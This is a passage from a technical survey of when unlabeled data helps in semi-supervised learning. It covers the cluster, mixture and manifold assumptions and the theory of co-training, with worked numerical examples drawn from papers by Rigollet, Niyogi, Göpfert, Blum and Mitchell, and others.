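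Those lower bounds typically fall as a power of m, no faster than 1/m. With 200 labels, the two clusters contribute at most 0.00005 to the excess error, so almost all of the remaining excess error comes from the gap. The total error therefore falls at the slow rate, and Rigollet concludes that a semi-supervised method can show a faster rate only if its error is measured solely inside the clusters.

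### Gaps that only the unlabeled sample can resolve

A supervised learner can find the clusters from labelled inputs alone if it has enough of them. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) used this in *Unlabeled data* to explain why semi-supervised methods help on some problems and not on others.

In this model, inputs come from a few connected regions of the d-dimensional unit cube, each with a density bounded away from zero. The narrowest gap between regions has width γ. Neighbouring points are about m^(−1/d) apart among m labelled inputs and about u^(−1/d) apart among u unlabeled inputs. A learner can recognise a gap only if it is wide compared with this spacing, because otherwise it looks like any other space between neighbours.

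In the plane, 100 labeled inputs are about 0.1 apart and a million unlabeled ones are about 0.001 apart, so a gap 0.02 wide is visible in the unlabeled inputs but not in the labeled ones. The table shows the full pattern, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Regions | Can labelled inputs reveal them? | Can unlabeled inputs reveal them? | Does unlabeled data help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
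| Gap wider than the labelled spacing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap between the two spacings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than the unlabeled spacing | No | No | No |
| Overlap wider than the unlabeled spacing | Not accurately enough | Yes | Yes |

The result in the last row arises because the densities of two overlapping regions add up, so the density jumps at the edge of the overlap. A learner with many unlabeled inputs can locate this jump, whereas a supervised learner averages across it.

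Singh and colleagues derive the table for regression, where the target is a number that varies smoothly within each region. For classification, they give a simpler example in which two separate regions have different best labels. The excess error of a learner that knows the regions falls exponentially in m. If the gap between the regions is small compared with the spacing between labelled points, every supervised learner has a worst-case error of at least the order of m^(−1/d).

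This also explains why results about rates can fail to show the benefit. If γ is fixed and m grows, the spacing between labelled points eventually drops below γ, and from then on the supervised learner does just as well, so the advantage exists only at finite sample sizes. When regions overlap, however, the regression rate itself can improve. Singh and colleagues contrast their finding with Rigollet's pessimism about rates, although his negative result is about inputs outside the clusters.

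The table assumes that the number of unlabeled inputs, u, is much larger than m^(2d), which for 100 labels in the plane means far more than 100 million. In ten dimensions, a million inputs are about 0.25 apart, so they would reveal only very wide gaps. Real data may have far fewer effective dimensions than recorded features, and something like this must be true of images for the argument to be relevant to them.

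*Errata for NIPS 2008 paper “Unlabeled data”*, by Singh, Nowak and Zhu, corrects flaws in the original proofs. It redefines γ to measure regions where their boundaries are closest, rather than where they are furthest apart. It also changes the density estimator and the rule for connecting inputs into regions. The main results still hold, with an extra error term that does not alter the conclusions.

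### Where low-density cuts go wrong

Ben-David and colleagues tested low-density separation on problems that look ideal for it, where the inputs lie on a line, each label has its own single-peaked distribution, and the two labels are equally common. They give three cases in which the point of lowest density is the wrong place to separate the labels.

Suppose two labels are equally likely and the inputs for each follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for label 0 and 2 for label 1. By symmetry, the best threshold is 1, which gives an error of 16%. But the two distributions overlap so much that their sum has a single peak, at 1, so the best threshold is where the inputs are densest. A learner that tries to place its threshold in a sparse region will move it away from 1. Its error is 42% at a threshold of 3 and approaches 50% further out.

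**Two unequal bell curves.** Now label 1 has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The valley between the peaks is lowest at about 2.4, while the best threshold is about 1.7. Ben-David and colleagues give errors of about 0.21 for the low-density cut and 0.17 for the best one. These figures appear to be sums of the two classes' error rates. Since each class makes up half of the inputs, the overall errors are about 0.107 and 0.085. Either way, the low-density cut makes about a quarter more mistakes.

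Suppose that, where the classes overlap, the density of label 0 falls to zero along a straight line with slope −1, and the density of label 1 rises from zero along a straight line with slope very slightly below 1. The best boundary is where the lines cross, about halfway through the overlap. But the total density keeps falling very slightly until the density of label 0 reaches zero, so it is lowest at the far end of the overlap. A boundary there mislabels every input of label 1 in the overlap, and its error is about twice the lowest possible.

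All three failures have the same cause. The best boundary is where the two densities are equal, while the lowest point of their sum is where one falls exactly as fast as the other rises, or where a density ends abruptly. These points can differ, and unlabeled data reveal only the sum. More unlabeled inputs would locate the wrong boundary more precisely, whereas choosing the threshold with the fewest errors on labeled examples would approach the best boundary as those examples increased.

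Ben-David and colleagues present these as cases where the cluster assumption, "vaguely stated", holds. Under the level-set definition, whether it holds depends on the example and on λ. For the equal bell curves, the assumption is false at every λ below the peak, because the level set is a single interval around 1 and the best label changes inside it. For the unequal curves, the density at the best boundary is slightly higher than at the peak of label 1, so the assumption is true only at levels so high that label 1 has no cluster. For the straight slopes, it is true at levels just above the density at the crossing. The disputed stretch then lies outside both clusters, and labels determine where to cut it.

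So the exact assumption still holds in the third case, where low-density separation doubles the error. But it is of little use in the other two cases, where the labels form natural groups that the density does not separate.

### Labels in proportion to the number of clusters

Even when the cluster assumption holds and the learner knows the clusters, it still needs labels from each one. Suppose a coin flip decides each cluster's label, as with the ten inputs described earlier. Then the learner will, on average, mislabel half of the clusters for which it has no label, no matter how many unlabeled inputs it has.

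For noisy labels, Ben-David and colleagues derive a lower bound from their theorem about biased coins. With k clusters, a semi-supervised learner needs on the order of

(k + ln(1/δ))/ε²

labels in the worst case. This may seem to contradict the exponential fall inside clusters. The difference is that the lower bound lets the lead of the better label shrink along with ε. If the lead is of order ε, the exponential bound also requires a number of labels of order 1/ε². With a fixed lead, the vote in each cluster settles quickly.

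They compare this with a supervised learner that divides the space into k Voronoi cells, each consisting of the points nearest to one of k centres. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of such partitions is of order kd, so about (kd + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels are enough. They conclude that, even under the cluster assumption, unlabeled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d.

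This comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it applies only when k cells can separate the clusters. Two cells cannot separate a round cluster from a ring around it, for example, because the border between two cells is a straight line. Second, a factor of d can be very large. A 32-by-32 grey-scale image has 1,024 features, and a method that reduced the number of labels a thousandfold would be a great success.

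### A recent method and its competitors

Tan and Zang measure the distance between two inputs along the shortest path between them, counting each step as shorter where the density is higher. This avoids both the search for clusters and the cut at the lowest density. In one version on the line, the length of each step is divided by the density. In the example with densities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the distance from 0.5 to 0.9 is then 1, while the distance from 1.3 to 1.7 is 2, although both intervals have the same ordinary length. The full definition, called the Fermat distance, also includes a root and a constant factor. Inputs in the same cluster become close even if they are far apart in the ordinary sense.

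Their simplest classifier takes a weighted vote among the nearest labelled neighbours under this distance. If the distance is known exactly, the classifier's error inside the clusters matches their exponential lower bound up to a logarithmic term. Estimating the distance adds an error that falls exponentially in the total number of inputs, whereas Rigollet's corresponding term falls only as a power. They do not try to prove that the classifier beats every supervised learner, a proof they say would require a very delicate choice of distributions.

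On synthetic, image and gene data, Tan and Zang report accuracy at least as high as that of leading graph-based semi-supervised classifiers. They chose the image and gene data because such data were most likely to satisfy the assumptions, so the results do not show how often real problems satisfy them.

For a hospital with a few hundred labeled scans, the more relevant comparison is with a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large collection of other data that the hospital fine-tunes using only its labeled scans. Such a model may already place scans of the same kind close together, in which case the hospital's unlabeled scans would add less. A semi-supervised method that outperforms other graph-based methods may still not outperform the fine-tuned model.

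## Mixture and manifold assumptions

The cluster assumption does not help with the equal bell curves of the last section, because their best threshold lies where the inputs are densest. A learner could still find that threshold without labels if it knew that the inputs came from two Gaussian distributions, one for each label. The mixture assumption provides this kind of knowledge by restricting the shape of each class, whereas the cluster assumption only restricts where the best label may change.

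Castelli and Cover studied the value of labels under this assumption in *On the exponential value of labeled samples* (1995) and in a second paper in 1996. In their model, as Niyogi explains in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning* (2013), the input density has the form

q(x) = μ · f(x) + (1 − μ) · g(x),

where f and g are the densities of the two classes and μ is the share of inputs that come from f. The mixture is *identifiable*, meaning that only one pair of components and one value of μ produce q. A learner with enough unlabeled inputs can therefore work out f, g and μ. This leaves two possible labelling rules: either inputs from f have label 1 and inputs from g have label 0, or the reverse.

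### Naming two known components

More unlabeled inputs cannot help a learner choose between these two rules, because q is the same under both. A classifier with error e under one rule has error 1 − e under the other, so without labels no learner can guarantee an error below 1/2.

Suppose the two components are those equal bell curves, with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. The learner knows that the best threshold is 1, which gives an error of 15.9%, but it doesn't know which side has label 1. It scores each of its k labelled examples by the distance from the threshold. The score is positive if the input is on the right with label 1 or on the left with label 0, and negative otherwise. If the total is positive, the learner assigns label 1 to the right-hand curve, and if it is negative, to the left-hand curve. This is the likelihood-ratio test for the two possible labellings, so no other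 rule has a better guarantee.

If the right-hand curve has label 1, each score has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The total then has mean k and standard deviation √k, and it is negative with probability Φ(−√k), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Labels | Chance of the wrong names | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 26.7% |
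| 4 | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| 9 | 0.13% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 15.9% |

For other components, the chance of the wrong names is at most

[2 · √(μ(1 − μ)) · ∫ √(f(x) · g(x)) dx]^k.

The integral measures how much the components overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical components. In the example, the whole bracket is 0.61, so each additional label lowers the bound by 39%. Castelli and Cover showed that the error approaches its lowest possible value exponentially fast in the number of labels.

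A learner given f, g and μ in advance could follow the same procedure without unlabeled inputs. Unlabeled data help here because the components differ from one problem to the next and the learner has to find them. It also has to assume the correct family of components, or it will settle on the wrong rule, as the clinic did with its wrong cough rates.

### Finding the components as well

A real learner has to estimate the components from a limited sample. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, asked whether such a learner can gain from labeled and unlabeled data at once. They studied two equally common Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means at β and −β. The length of β, written s, measures how well separated the classes are, and is 1 in the example above.

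A supervised learner can estimate β by reversing the sign of every input from the second class and then averaging all the inputs. Unlabeled inputs provide less information about β. Their variance is 1 + s² along β and 1 in every other direction, so a learner can look for the direction in which they vary most. It then uses labels only to decide which end belongs to which class. Țifrea and colleagues call this two-stage method "wasteful" because it doesn't use the labels to improve the boundary.

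With ℓ labeled and u unlabeled inputs and s ≤ 1, the three excess errors have the following orders, up to some logarithmic factors. Each also contains a factor of e^(−s²/2).

| Method | Excess error |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised | d/(s·ℓ) |
| Two-stage, with enough labels to name the classes | d/(s³·u) |
| Best semi-supervised | d/(s·ℓ + s³·u) |

It therefore takes about 1/s² unlabeled inputs to replace one labeled input, or about four when s = 0.5 and a hundred when s = 0.1.

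The best semi-supervised rate, in the last row, is the better of the other two rates up to a constant factor, because adding two positive numbers at most doubles the larger one. A learner that knows s can achieve this rate by using only one of the two methods, or by returning a trivial answer when s is too small for either to work. If u grows faster than ℓ, the advantage over supervised learning grows without limit, but the advantage over the two-stage method stays bounded. The reverse holds if ℓ grows faster than u.

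Halving the excess error can still matter. With s = 0.5, 1,000 labels and 4,000 unlabeled inputs, the terms s·ℓ and s³·u are both 500. If the two estimates of β are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them roughly halves the excess error. If one estimate has only a tenth of the other's excess error, the best weighted average reduces that smaller error by only 9%.

Țifrea and colleagues tested such a weighted average on simulated data with two features, 20 labels and 2,000 unlabeled inputs. It had a lower error than either method at every separation they tried, and the improvement was largest when the separation was moderate. On ten real two-class problems, including pairs of handwritten digits, the weighted average could also beat both methods, as could a form of self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels that it or an earlier classifier has assigned.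 These experiments used linear classifiers, and the theorem covers only this symmetric Gaussian family, so neither rules out a faster rate for other kinds of data.

### Inputs on a manifold

A mixture model describes how the inputs in each class are distributed. The manifold assumption concerns the shape of the set on which inputs lie. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable may have thousands of pixels each, but they all lie near one closed curve because only the angle changes.

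Mey and Loog warn that the term "manifold assumption" has two meanings. Some researchers assume only that the inputs lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Others also assume that inputs close to each other along the manifold have similar label probabilities.

*Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression* (Lafferty and Wasserman, 2007) showed that in regression, the first meaning alone is not a reason to use unlabeled data. Suppose the inputs have d features and the target is a number that varies smoothly with them (roughly, with bounded second derivatives). The best worst-case squared error with n labels is of order n^(−4/(4+d)). If the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension r, this improves to n^(−4/(4+r)). With 20 features, halving the error takes 64 times as many labels in general but only four times as many on a manifold of dimension 4.

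A supervised learner can reach the faster rate without knowing the manifold. It predicts the target from labelled examples within some distance of the new input, all of which lie on the manifold. The best distance depends on the manifold's dimension r, but the learner can use half of its labelled examples to try one distance for each possible r, then keep the distance that best predicts the other half. Lafferty and Wasserman prove that this method achieves the faster rate up to logarithmic factors when r is at least 4.

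They also analyse a common graph-based method that penalises different predictions at linked inputs. Its error is of the same order as that of ordinary smoothing with labelled examples.

### Niyogi's circle

Niyogi found a very large benefit in a classification problem that uses the second meaning. The inputs are spread evenly along a closed curve, a circle bent without stretching. Half of the curve has label 1 and the other half label 0, but the learner does not know where the halves begin.

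A learner that knows the curve only has to find the two opposite points where the label changes, and either point determines the other. With 99 labels, the midpoint rule has an expected error of 0.5%. Niyogi proves that no supervised learner converges for the whole family of curves.

To show that a learner with n labels can fail, Niyogi constructs many curves that share 2n short segments of equal length. On each curve, thin links connect every segment either to a part with label 1 or to a part with label 0. Across the curves, these connections produce every possible labelling of the segments. The links are so short that the sample will almost certainly miss them. At least n segments contain no labelled example, and the learner can do no better than guess their labels at random. On average over the curves, it therefore mislabels at least a quarter of the inputs on the segments.

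Knowing the curve would not help if each segment's label were independent of the others. Niyogi calls this knowledge "only one step of the argument". The learner must also assume that labels vary smoothly along the curve, or in this case that they change only twice.

Lafferty and Wasserman also assume a smooth target, but in their setting inputs that are close in ordinary distance have similar target values, so a supervised learner can average over neighbours. On Niyogi's curves, segments that are close in ordinary distance may be far apart along the curve and so have opposite labels. Knowing the manifold helps when labels depend on distance along it and ordinary distance approximates that distance poorly.

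Ordinary distance becomes a better guide as labelled examples become denser, provided that the curve does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. Niyogi also proves that, for any number N, there is a family of such curves on which every supervised learner's worst-case error stays above a constant until it has N labels. Far beyond N, supervised and manifold-based learners have the same rate.

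N can be enormous because a space with many features has room for a very long curve. In a unit square, a curve that stays 0.1 away from itself can be about 10 units long. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, the upper bound on its length from volume alone is over 100 billion units. Niyogi concludes that the asymptotic rate may have little practical relevance.

An assumption about labels can also come from the hypothesis class. Mey and Loog describe a construction by Globerson, Livni and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) in which inputs lie on a few shapes defined by polynomial equations. Each classifier gives label 1 to one such shape, or a combination of them, and label 0 to everything else. Two different circles, for example, cross at no more than two points, so a classifier gives almost all of any circle the same label. A learner that knows the shapes only has to find one label for each. The same holds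 for the best classifier when labels are noisy, so the agnostic conjecture of Ben-David and colleagues also fails in full generality.

Lafferty and Wasserman found that the regression rate also improves if the target function has the same second derivatives as the input density. Local regression errs mainly because the target curves between neighbouring inputs, and under this assumption a learner that knows the density can calculate and subtract that error. The rate improves from n^(−4/(4+d)) to n^(−8/(8+d)), so with 20 features, halving the error takes about 11 times as many labels instead of 64 times. There is no obvious reason for real data to have this property, and Lafferty and Wasserman suggest a weaker version in which a few unknown parameters relate the two sets of derivatives.

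### Three kinds of favourable comparison

Göpfert and colleagues argue that many demonstrations of this sort make unlabeled data look more useful than they are. They propose a stricter test, in which the family of problems stays fixed and the number of unlabeled inputs is set in advance as a function u(ℓ) of the number of labels ℓ. Unlabeled data help if, as ℓ grows, the best semi-supervised learner's worst-case excess error becomes negligible compared with the best supervised learner's, so reducing the error by a constant factor doesn't count, however large the factor.

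**Knowing the input distribution.** Castelli and Cover (1995) and Niyogi, in his main theorem, compare a supervised learner with one that knows the input distribution D. Göpfert and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if no supervised learner can learn a family of problems, no semi-supervised learner can learn it with u(ℓ) unlabeled inputs, for any function u.

To prove this, suppose a semi-supervised learner reaches an error of 5% with 100 labels and 10,000 unlabeled inputs. A supervised learner with 10,100 labels can ignore 10,000 of those labels, run the same procedure and also reach 5%. So if the semi-supervised error goes to zero as ℓ grows, the supervised error does too.

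Niyogi's circle therefore becomes unlearnable again if the size of the unlabeled sample is fixed in advance. A large enough sample would reveal the links in any given curve, but for every fixed size, the family contains a curve whose links are too short to detect with a sample of that size.

The theorem only rules out unlabeled data making an unlearnable problem learnable. Unlabeled data can still be useful, because 10,100 labels may cost far more than 100. The same argument shows that unlabeled data can improve the rate only if the number of unlabeled inputs, u, grows faster than linearly in the number of labels, ℓ. If there are nine unlabeled inputs for every label, a supervised learner with ten times as many labels does at least as well. When the supervised error falls as 1/√ℓ, ten times as many labels reduce it by a factor of about 3.2, so the unlabeled data cannot reduce it by more than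 that.

Göpfert and colleagues illustrate changing the family with the sample size using their two-input example. The more common input has probability 1/2 + β, and its label is 1 with probability 1/2 + α. In the original version, where β can be arbitrarily small whatever the value of α, no fixed u(ℓ) improves the 1/√ℓ rate.

Now suppose that a learner with ℓ labels faces only problems where β is at least 1/√ℓ. With ℓ² unlabeled inputs, the semi-supervised excess error is at most e^(−2ℓ), while the supervised one is still of order 1/√ℓ. But the family of problems grows with ℓ, adding harder problems just as the semi-supervised learner becomes able to solve them. The more common input has a probability of at least 0.6 with 100 labels, but the minimum falls to 0.51 with 10,000.

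Göpfert and colleagues make the same objection to Singh, Nowak and Zhu's result about gaps that only the unlabeled sample can resolve. It also applies to Niyogi's theorem about N labels, because the family depends on N. The objection is sound for claims about rates, but a hospital with 300 labeled scans has a single problem with a fixed sample size. A large improvement at that size is valuable even if it would disappear with a million labels.

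If β is always at least 0.1, the family is fixed, but the distribution becomes easy to estimate. A supervised learner can identify the more common input from its labeled examples alone, so its error already falls exponentially, and unlabeled data only make it fall faster. In other problems, such as Gaussian mixtures with a fixed separation s, a restriction of this kind does allow a better rate, but the result then depends on a lower limit on s.

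The exponential fall in the bell-curve example depends on such a limit even when the learner knows both components exactly. With k labels, the learner chooses the wrong names with probability Φ(−s√k), which adds about 0.8s to the error when s is small. Setting s = 0.75/√k gives a different mixture for each k, with an expected excess error of about 0.14/√k, or 0.014 with 100 labels and 0.0014 with 10,000. The excess error falls exponentially for each fixed pair of components, but the worst case over the whole family falls only as 1/√k.

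### Rate improvements that pass the test

When α = β, the two-input example avoids all three patterns. The learner that ignores labels and only counts inputs has excess error of at most about 0.61/√(ℓ + u), while the supervised rate is still 1/√ℓ.

This bound gives an exponential rate only if the number of unlabeled inputs, u, grows exponentially with the number of labels, ℓ. If u = e^ℓ, a learner with 20 labels also has about 485 million unlabeled inputs, and its excess error is at most about 0.00003.

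Göpfert and colleagues get a less extreme result by combining this problem with an ordinary realizable one of finite VC dimension, with half of all inputs coming from each. A supervised learner's error falls as 1/√ℓ because of the two-input half. With ℓ² unlabeled inputs, the error on that half falls as 1/ℓ, the same rate as on the realizable half, so the overall error also falls as 1/ℓ. More unlabeled inputs cannot improve this rate, because learning the realizable half still requires labels.

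This construction meets their criteria, but it uses the labels and the unlabeled inputs for separate halves of the problem. It therefore doesn't show that combining them on the same boundary can improve the rate, the kind of gain that Țifrea and colleagues ruled out for their Gaussian family. Göpfert and colleagues leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

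## Conditional independence of views in co-training

Co-training relies on an assumption about how two views of the same input occur together, whereas the cluster, mixture and manifold assumptions concern the shape of the input distribution. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* and proved the best-known theorem about it. Their task was to find the home pages of university courses on the web. The first view, x₁, was the words on a page, and the second, x₂, was the words in links to that page.

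### Two separate premises

The first premise, *sufficiency*, is the usual multi-view assumption that some classifier f₁ in a hypothesis class H₁ gives the correct label from x₁ alone, and some f₂ in a class H₂ gives it from x₂ alone. The two classifiers therefore agree on every pair of views that can occur.

The second premise is *conditional independence*. Once the label is known, one view gives no further information about the other:

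Pr[x₁ | x₂, label] = Pr[x₁ | label], and the same with x₁ and x₂ exchanged.

If you know that a link leads to a course page, its wording doesn't help you predict the words on that page.

Suppose each view is a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and both numbers are below 0.5 exactly when the label is 1. Neither view alone has clumps or gaps that mark the threshold. But if the views are independent given the label, the unlabeled pairs, plotted in a square, evenly fill the lower-left and upper-right quarters and leave the other two empty. The learner can find both thresholds at the corner where the filled quarters meet, and then needs only one labeled example to determine which quarter has label 1.

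With sufficiency alone, the pairs still lie in those two quarters but need not fill them. If the second number always equals the first, every pair lies on the diagonal, and the threshold could be anywhere along it. Independence alone is not enough either, because two numbers drawn independently of each other and of the label are independent given the label, but neither predicts it.

Blum and Mitchell found independence somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people usually write a page and the links to it, but they noted that their own theorem makes it look less plausible. Under independence, any course page can occur with any link text that leads to course pages, so two classifiers that never disagree must give all of these the same label. Only four pairs of classifiers never disagree: the correct pair, the same pair with its labels reversed, and the two pairs that give every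 input the same label. Unlabeled pages would then be almost enough to separate course pages from other pages, which is a strong assumption about the web.

### The algorithm

Co-training starts with a few labelled pages and many unlabeled ones. In Blum and Mitchell's experiment it ran as follows:

1. Draw a pool of 75 unlabeled pages at random.
2. Train one classifier on the words of the labelled pages and another on the words in the links to them.
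3. From the pool, take the one page that each classifier most confidently labels as a course page, and the three that it most confidently labels as something else.
4. Add these pages, up to eight in total, to the labelled set with the labels that the classifiers gave them.
5. Refill the pool and repeat from step 2, for 30 rounds.

Co-training works because a page can be easy to classify from one view and hard to classify from the other. A link may clearly identify a course page even when the page's own words are unlike those of any labelled page. The link classifier then gives the page a pseudolabel, and the page classifier can learn new words from it. If the views are independent given the label, the course pages with the clearest links have the same distribution of words as course pages in general.

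### Why a weak predictor is enough

The theorem concerns a simpler procedure that starts with a *weakly useful* predictor h on the first view. This predictor must label a non-negligible share of inputs as positive, and those inputs must be noticeably more likely than average to be truly positive. For example, h might label a page as positive if it contains the word "handouts". Blum and Mitchell prove that such a predictor and enough unlabeled pairs suffice for learning if the views are independent given the label and H₂ is learnable from labels with random errors.

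The learner applies h to the first view of each unlabeled pair and uses its prediction as a pseudolabel for the second view. It then trains a noise-tolerant algorithm on the pseudolabeled second views. The resulting classifier can supply much better pseudolabels for the first view.

Let α be the share of positive inputs that h labels 0, and β the share of negative inputs that h labels 1. Among pairs with the same label, whether h mislabels a pair depends only on x₁, and x₁ has the same distribution whatever the second view x₂ is. So h mislabels a share α of the pairs with any given positive x₂, and a share β of the pairs with any given negative x₂. On the second view, the pseudolabels are therefore the correct labels with random errors, at rate α for positives and β for negatives.

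Errors of this kind leave the correct labels recoverable as long as α + β < 1, which means that h labels positives 1 more often than it labels negatives 1. Let p be the share of inputs that are positive, c the share that h labels 1, and q the share of those that really are positive. Then

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)),

which is below 1 whenever q is greater than p. If c and q − p are both at least τ, the sum is at most 1 − 4τ².

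Only the second view has to be sufficient for this derivation. The first view just has to support a weak predictor, although learning an accurate classifier on that view would require it to be sufficient too.

### A predictor worse than a constant guess

Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, and that "handouts" appears on 45% of them and on 15% of other pages. The predictor h then labels 21.6% of pages 1, and fewer than half of those are course pages. Its error is 23.8%, which is higher than the 22% error of a rule that labels every page 0. But h is still weakly useful, because α + β = 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, which is below 1.

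The learner can then group the unlabeled pages by the phrase in the link that leads to them. Because the two views are conditionally independent given the class, "handouts" appears on about 45% of the pages reached through any phrase that leads to course pages, and on about 15% of the pages reached through any other phrase. Both rates are below one half, so if the learner gives each phrase the majority pseudolabel, it labels every phrase 0 and misses every course page.

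A threshold of 30% recovers the correct label of every phrase, given enough pages per phrase to estimate its rate. With 100 pages per phrase, a course phrase is misclassified about 0.2% of the time. The learner can choose the threshold without labels because the rates cluster around 15% and 45%, but it must know that h favours course pages to tell which cluster has label 1.

Standard noise-tolerant learners require a single error rate below one half for both labels. Blum and Mitchell meet this requirement by adding more noise. Here, changing each pseudolabel of 0 to 1 with probability 2/7 lowers the error rate for course pages from 55% to 39.3% and raises the rate for other pages from 15% to 39.3%, so a majority vote now gives the right answer. If α and β are unknown, the learner can try every possible number of changes and compare the resulting classifiers on a separate test set.

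Few real link phrases lead to 100 pages, so a learner has to generalise from one phrase to another. The theorem therefore requires H₂ to be learnable despite random errors. Blum and Mitchell note that this requirement holds for every class learnable in the statistical query model, in which a learner uses estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples.

### The web-page experiment of 1998

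Blum and Mitchell tested the iterative algorithm on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. In each of five runs, they set aside 263 random pages for testing, gave the learner 12 labeled pages (three course pages and nine others), and left the remaining 776 unlabeled. Both classifiers used naive Bayes, which treats the words as independent given the label. A third, combined classifier multiplied their probabilities. The table gives average error rates on the test pages.

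| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Labelling every page as not a course page gives an error of 22%. Co-training reduced the number of test pages that the combined classifier mislabelled from about 29 to about 13.

The page classifier improved far more than the link classifier. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express the target accurately, in which case the link view is not sufficient. The link classifier could still help the page classifier, as one would expect from the theorem, because a view that only supplies pseudolabels does not have to be accurate.

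Blum and Mitchell acknowledge that their evidence is limited to one data set and one target. They also used one course page for every three other pages to match the true class ratio, which a user with 12 random labels would not know precisely. They compared co-training only with classifiers that used no unlabeled data, so the gain might have come from the unlabeled pages rather than the split into two views.

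The theorem does not directly explain the result either. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, point out that the theorem has no apparent connection to the iterative algorithm. It also gives no bound on a classifier's error in terms of quantities a user can measure.

### Disagreement as a bound on error

Dasgupta and colleagues give such a bound, based on how often the classifiers on the two views disagree. If the views are independent given the label, their classifiers can agree more often than chance only because both are correlated with the label. Therefore, if two non-constant classifiers agree almost perfectly, both are close to the true label or to its reverse.

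Suppose h₁ and h₂, which each use a different view, disagree on 5% of the pages that h₂ labels 1 and on 5% of the pages that h₂ labels 0. Let a be the share of true positives that h₁ labels 0, and b the share of true negatives that h₁ labels 0.

By independence, h₁ has these same rates a and b whichever label h₂ gives. Among the pages that h₂ labels 1, h₁ labels 5% as 0, and this share is a weighted average of a and b. Among the pages that h₂ labels 0, h₁ labels 95% as 0, which is another weighted average of a and b. So one rate is below one half and the other is above it. Suppose a is the lower one.

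Since b is above one half, truly negative pages can make up at most 10% of the pages that h₂ labels 1, or else they alone would push the disagreement there above 5%. Truly positive pages make up at least 90% and contribute at least 0.9a to the disagreement, so a is at most 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%. For a disagreement rate d below one half, the bound on a is d/(1 − 2d).

If b is the lower rate, the same argument shows that h₁ is nearly correct once its labels are reversed. The learner cannot distinguish these two cases with unlabeled pairs alone, but it can with a few labels. With more than two classes, the learner recovers the labels up to a permutation.

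With a finite sample, the bound includes an extra term for sampling error, which grows with the number of bits needed to describe the two classifiers. For two classifiers of 100 bits each, an observed disagreement of 5%, and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 9.1% if h₂ assigns each label to 100,000 unlabeled pages, and 6.6% if it assigns each label to a million. More complex classifiers therefore require more unlabeled pairs, but labels are still needed only to identify the permutation.

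The theorem also covers *partial* rules, which may abstain. Suppose a rule is always correct but answers on only 1% of inputs. If it had to guess at random on the rest, its error would be 49.5%, which 10,000 examples could not reliably distinguish from 50%. The bound for partial rules can still establish that the rule's answers are almost always correct. This partly justifies adding only the most confident labels in each round of co-training.

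### Learning from a single label

Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumes that a weak predictor is already available, but finding one normally requires some labels. Balcan and Blum showed that one label in total can be enough if the hypothesis classes for both views consist of linear separators, which label inputs by which side of a plane they fall on.

Suppose that the true boundary is a plane through the origin and that the direction from the origin to every input is at least 9 degrees away from it. The starting point is a random guess, which is another plane through the origin, with label 1 given to the side that more nearly faces the same way as the true positive side. On average, the guess gives label 1 to at least 55% of positives and at most 45% of negatives. At least 1 in 19 such planes therefore have a gap of five percentage points or more between these rates, which makes them weak predictors.

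The learner doesn't know which planes are useful or which side of each is positive, but it can run the procedure starting from many of them. It keeps a pair of classifiers that almost always agree, provided neither gives nearly every example the same label. Only the correct pair and the same pair with its labels flipped meet both conditions, so the learner needs just one labeled example to choose between them.

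Independence reduces the number of labels a learner needs, even when it has no unlabeled data. In the square example, suppose a supervised learner has 100 labelled pairs, about 50 of them positive. It applies the right-most-point rule to each view and labels a new pair 1 if either number is at or below its view's threshold.

This rule never mislabels a negative. It misses a positive only when both numbers fall in the strips between the learner's thresholds and the true ones. Each strip contains about 2% of positives on average. Since the views are independent given the label, both numbers fall in their strips for about 0.04% of positives, which makes the overall error about 0.02%. With only one view, the error would be about 1%, and reaching 0.02% would take about 5,000 labels.

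Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi examined this effect for general hypothesis classes to find out how much of co-training's saving in labels comes from its premises alone. They found that these premises significantly reduce the number of labels a supervised learner needs. Unlabeled data can add a much larger saving, since a learner that knows the distribution of pairs in the square needs only one label.

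### Identical views

If the second view is an exact copy of the first, sufficiency still holds, because any classifier that works on one view also works on the other. But every classifier agrees perfectly with its copy, whether it is right or wrong, so agreement provides no information about the labels. Blum and Mitchell mention this as a case in which unlabeled pairs may be useless.

All the limits on a learner with one view then apply again. For example, a learner that knows the input distribution still needs at least the 2,994 labels calculated earlier to learn a threshold, whereas it would need only one with independent views.

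Training on pseudolabels fails in the same way. All pages with a given second view now have the same first view, so the predictor h gives them the same pseudolabel. In the "handouts" example, the rates of 15% and 45% become 0% for some second views and 100% for others. If H₂ contains a copy of h, that copy fits every pseudolabel, but its error is still 23.8%. The two classifiers never disagree, so the formula d/(1 − 2d) would wrongly give an error of zero.

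### Shared errors

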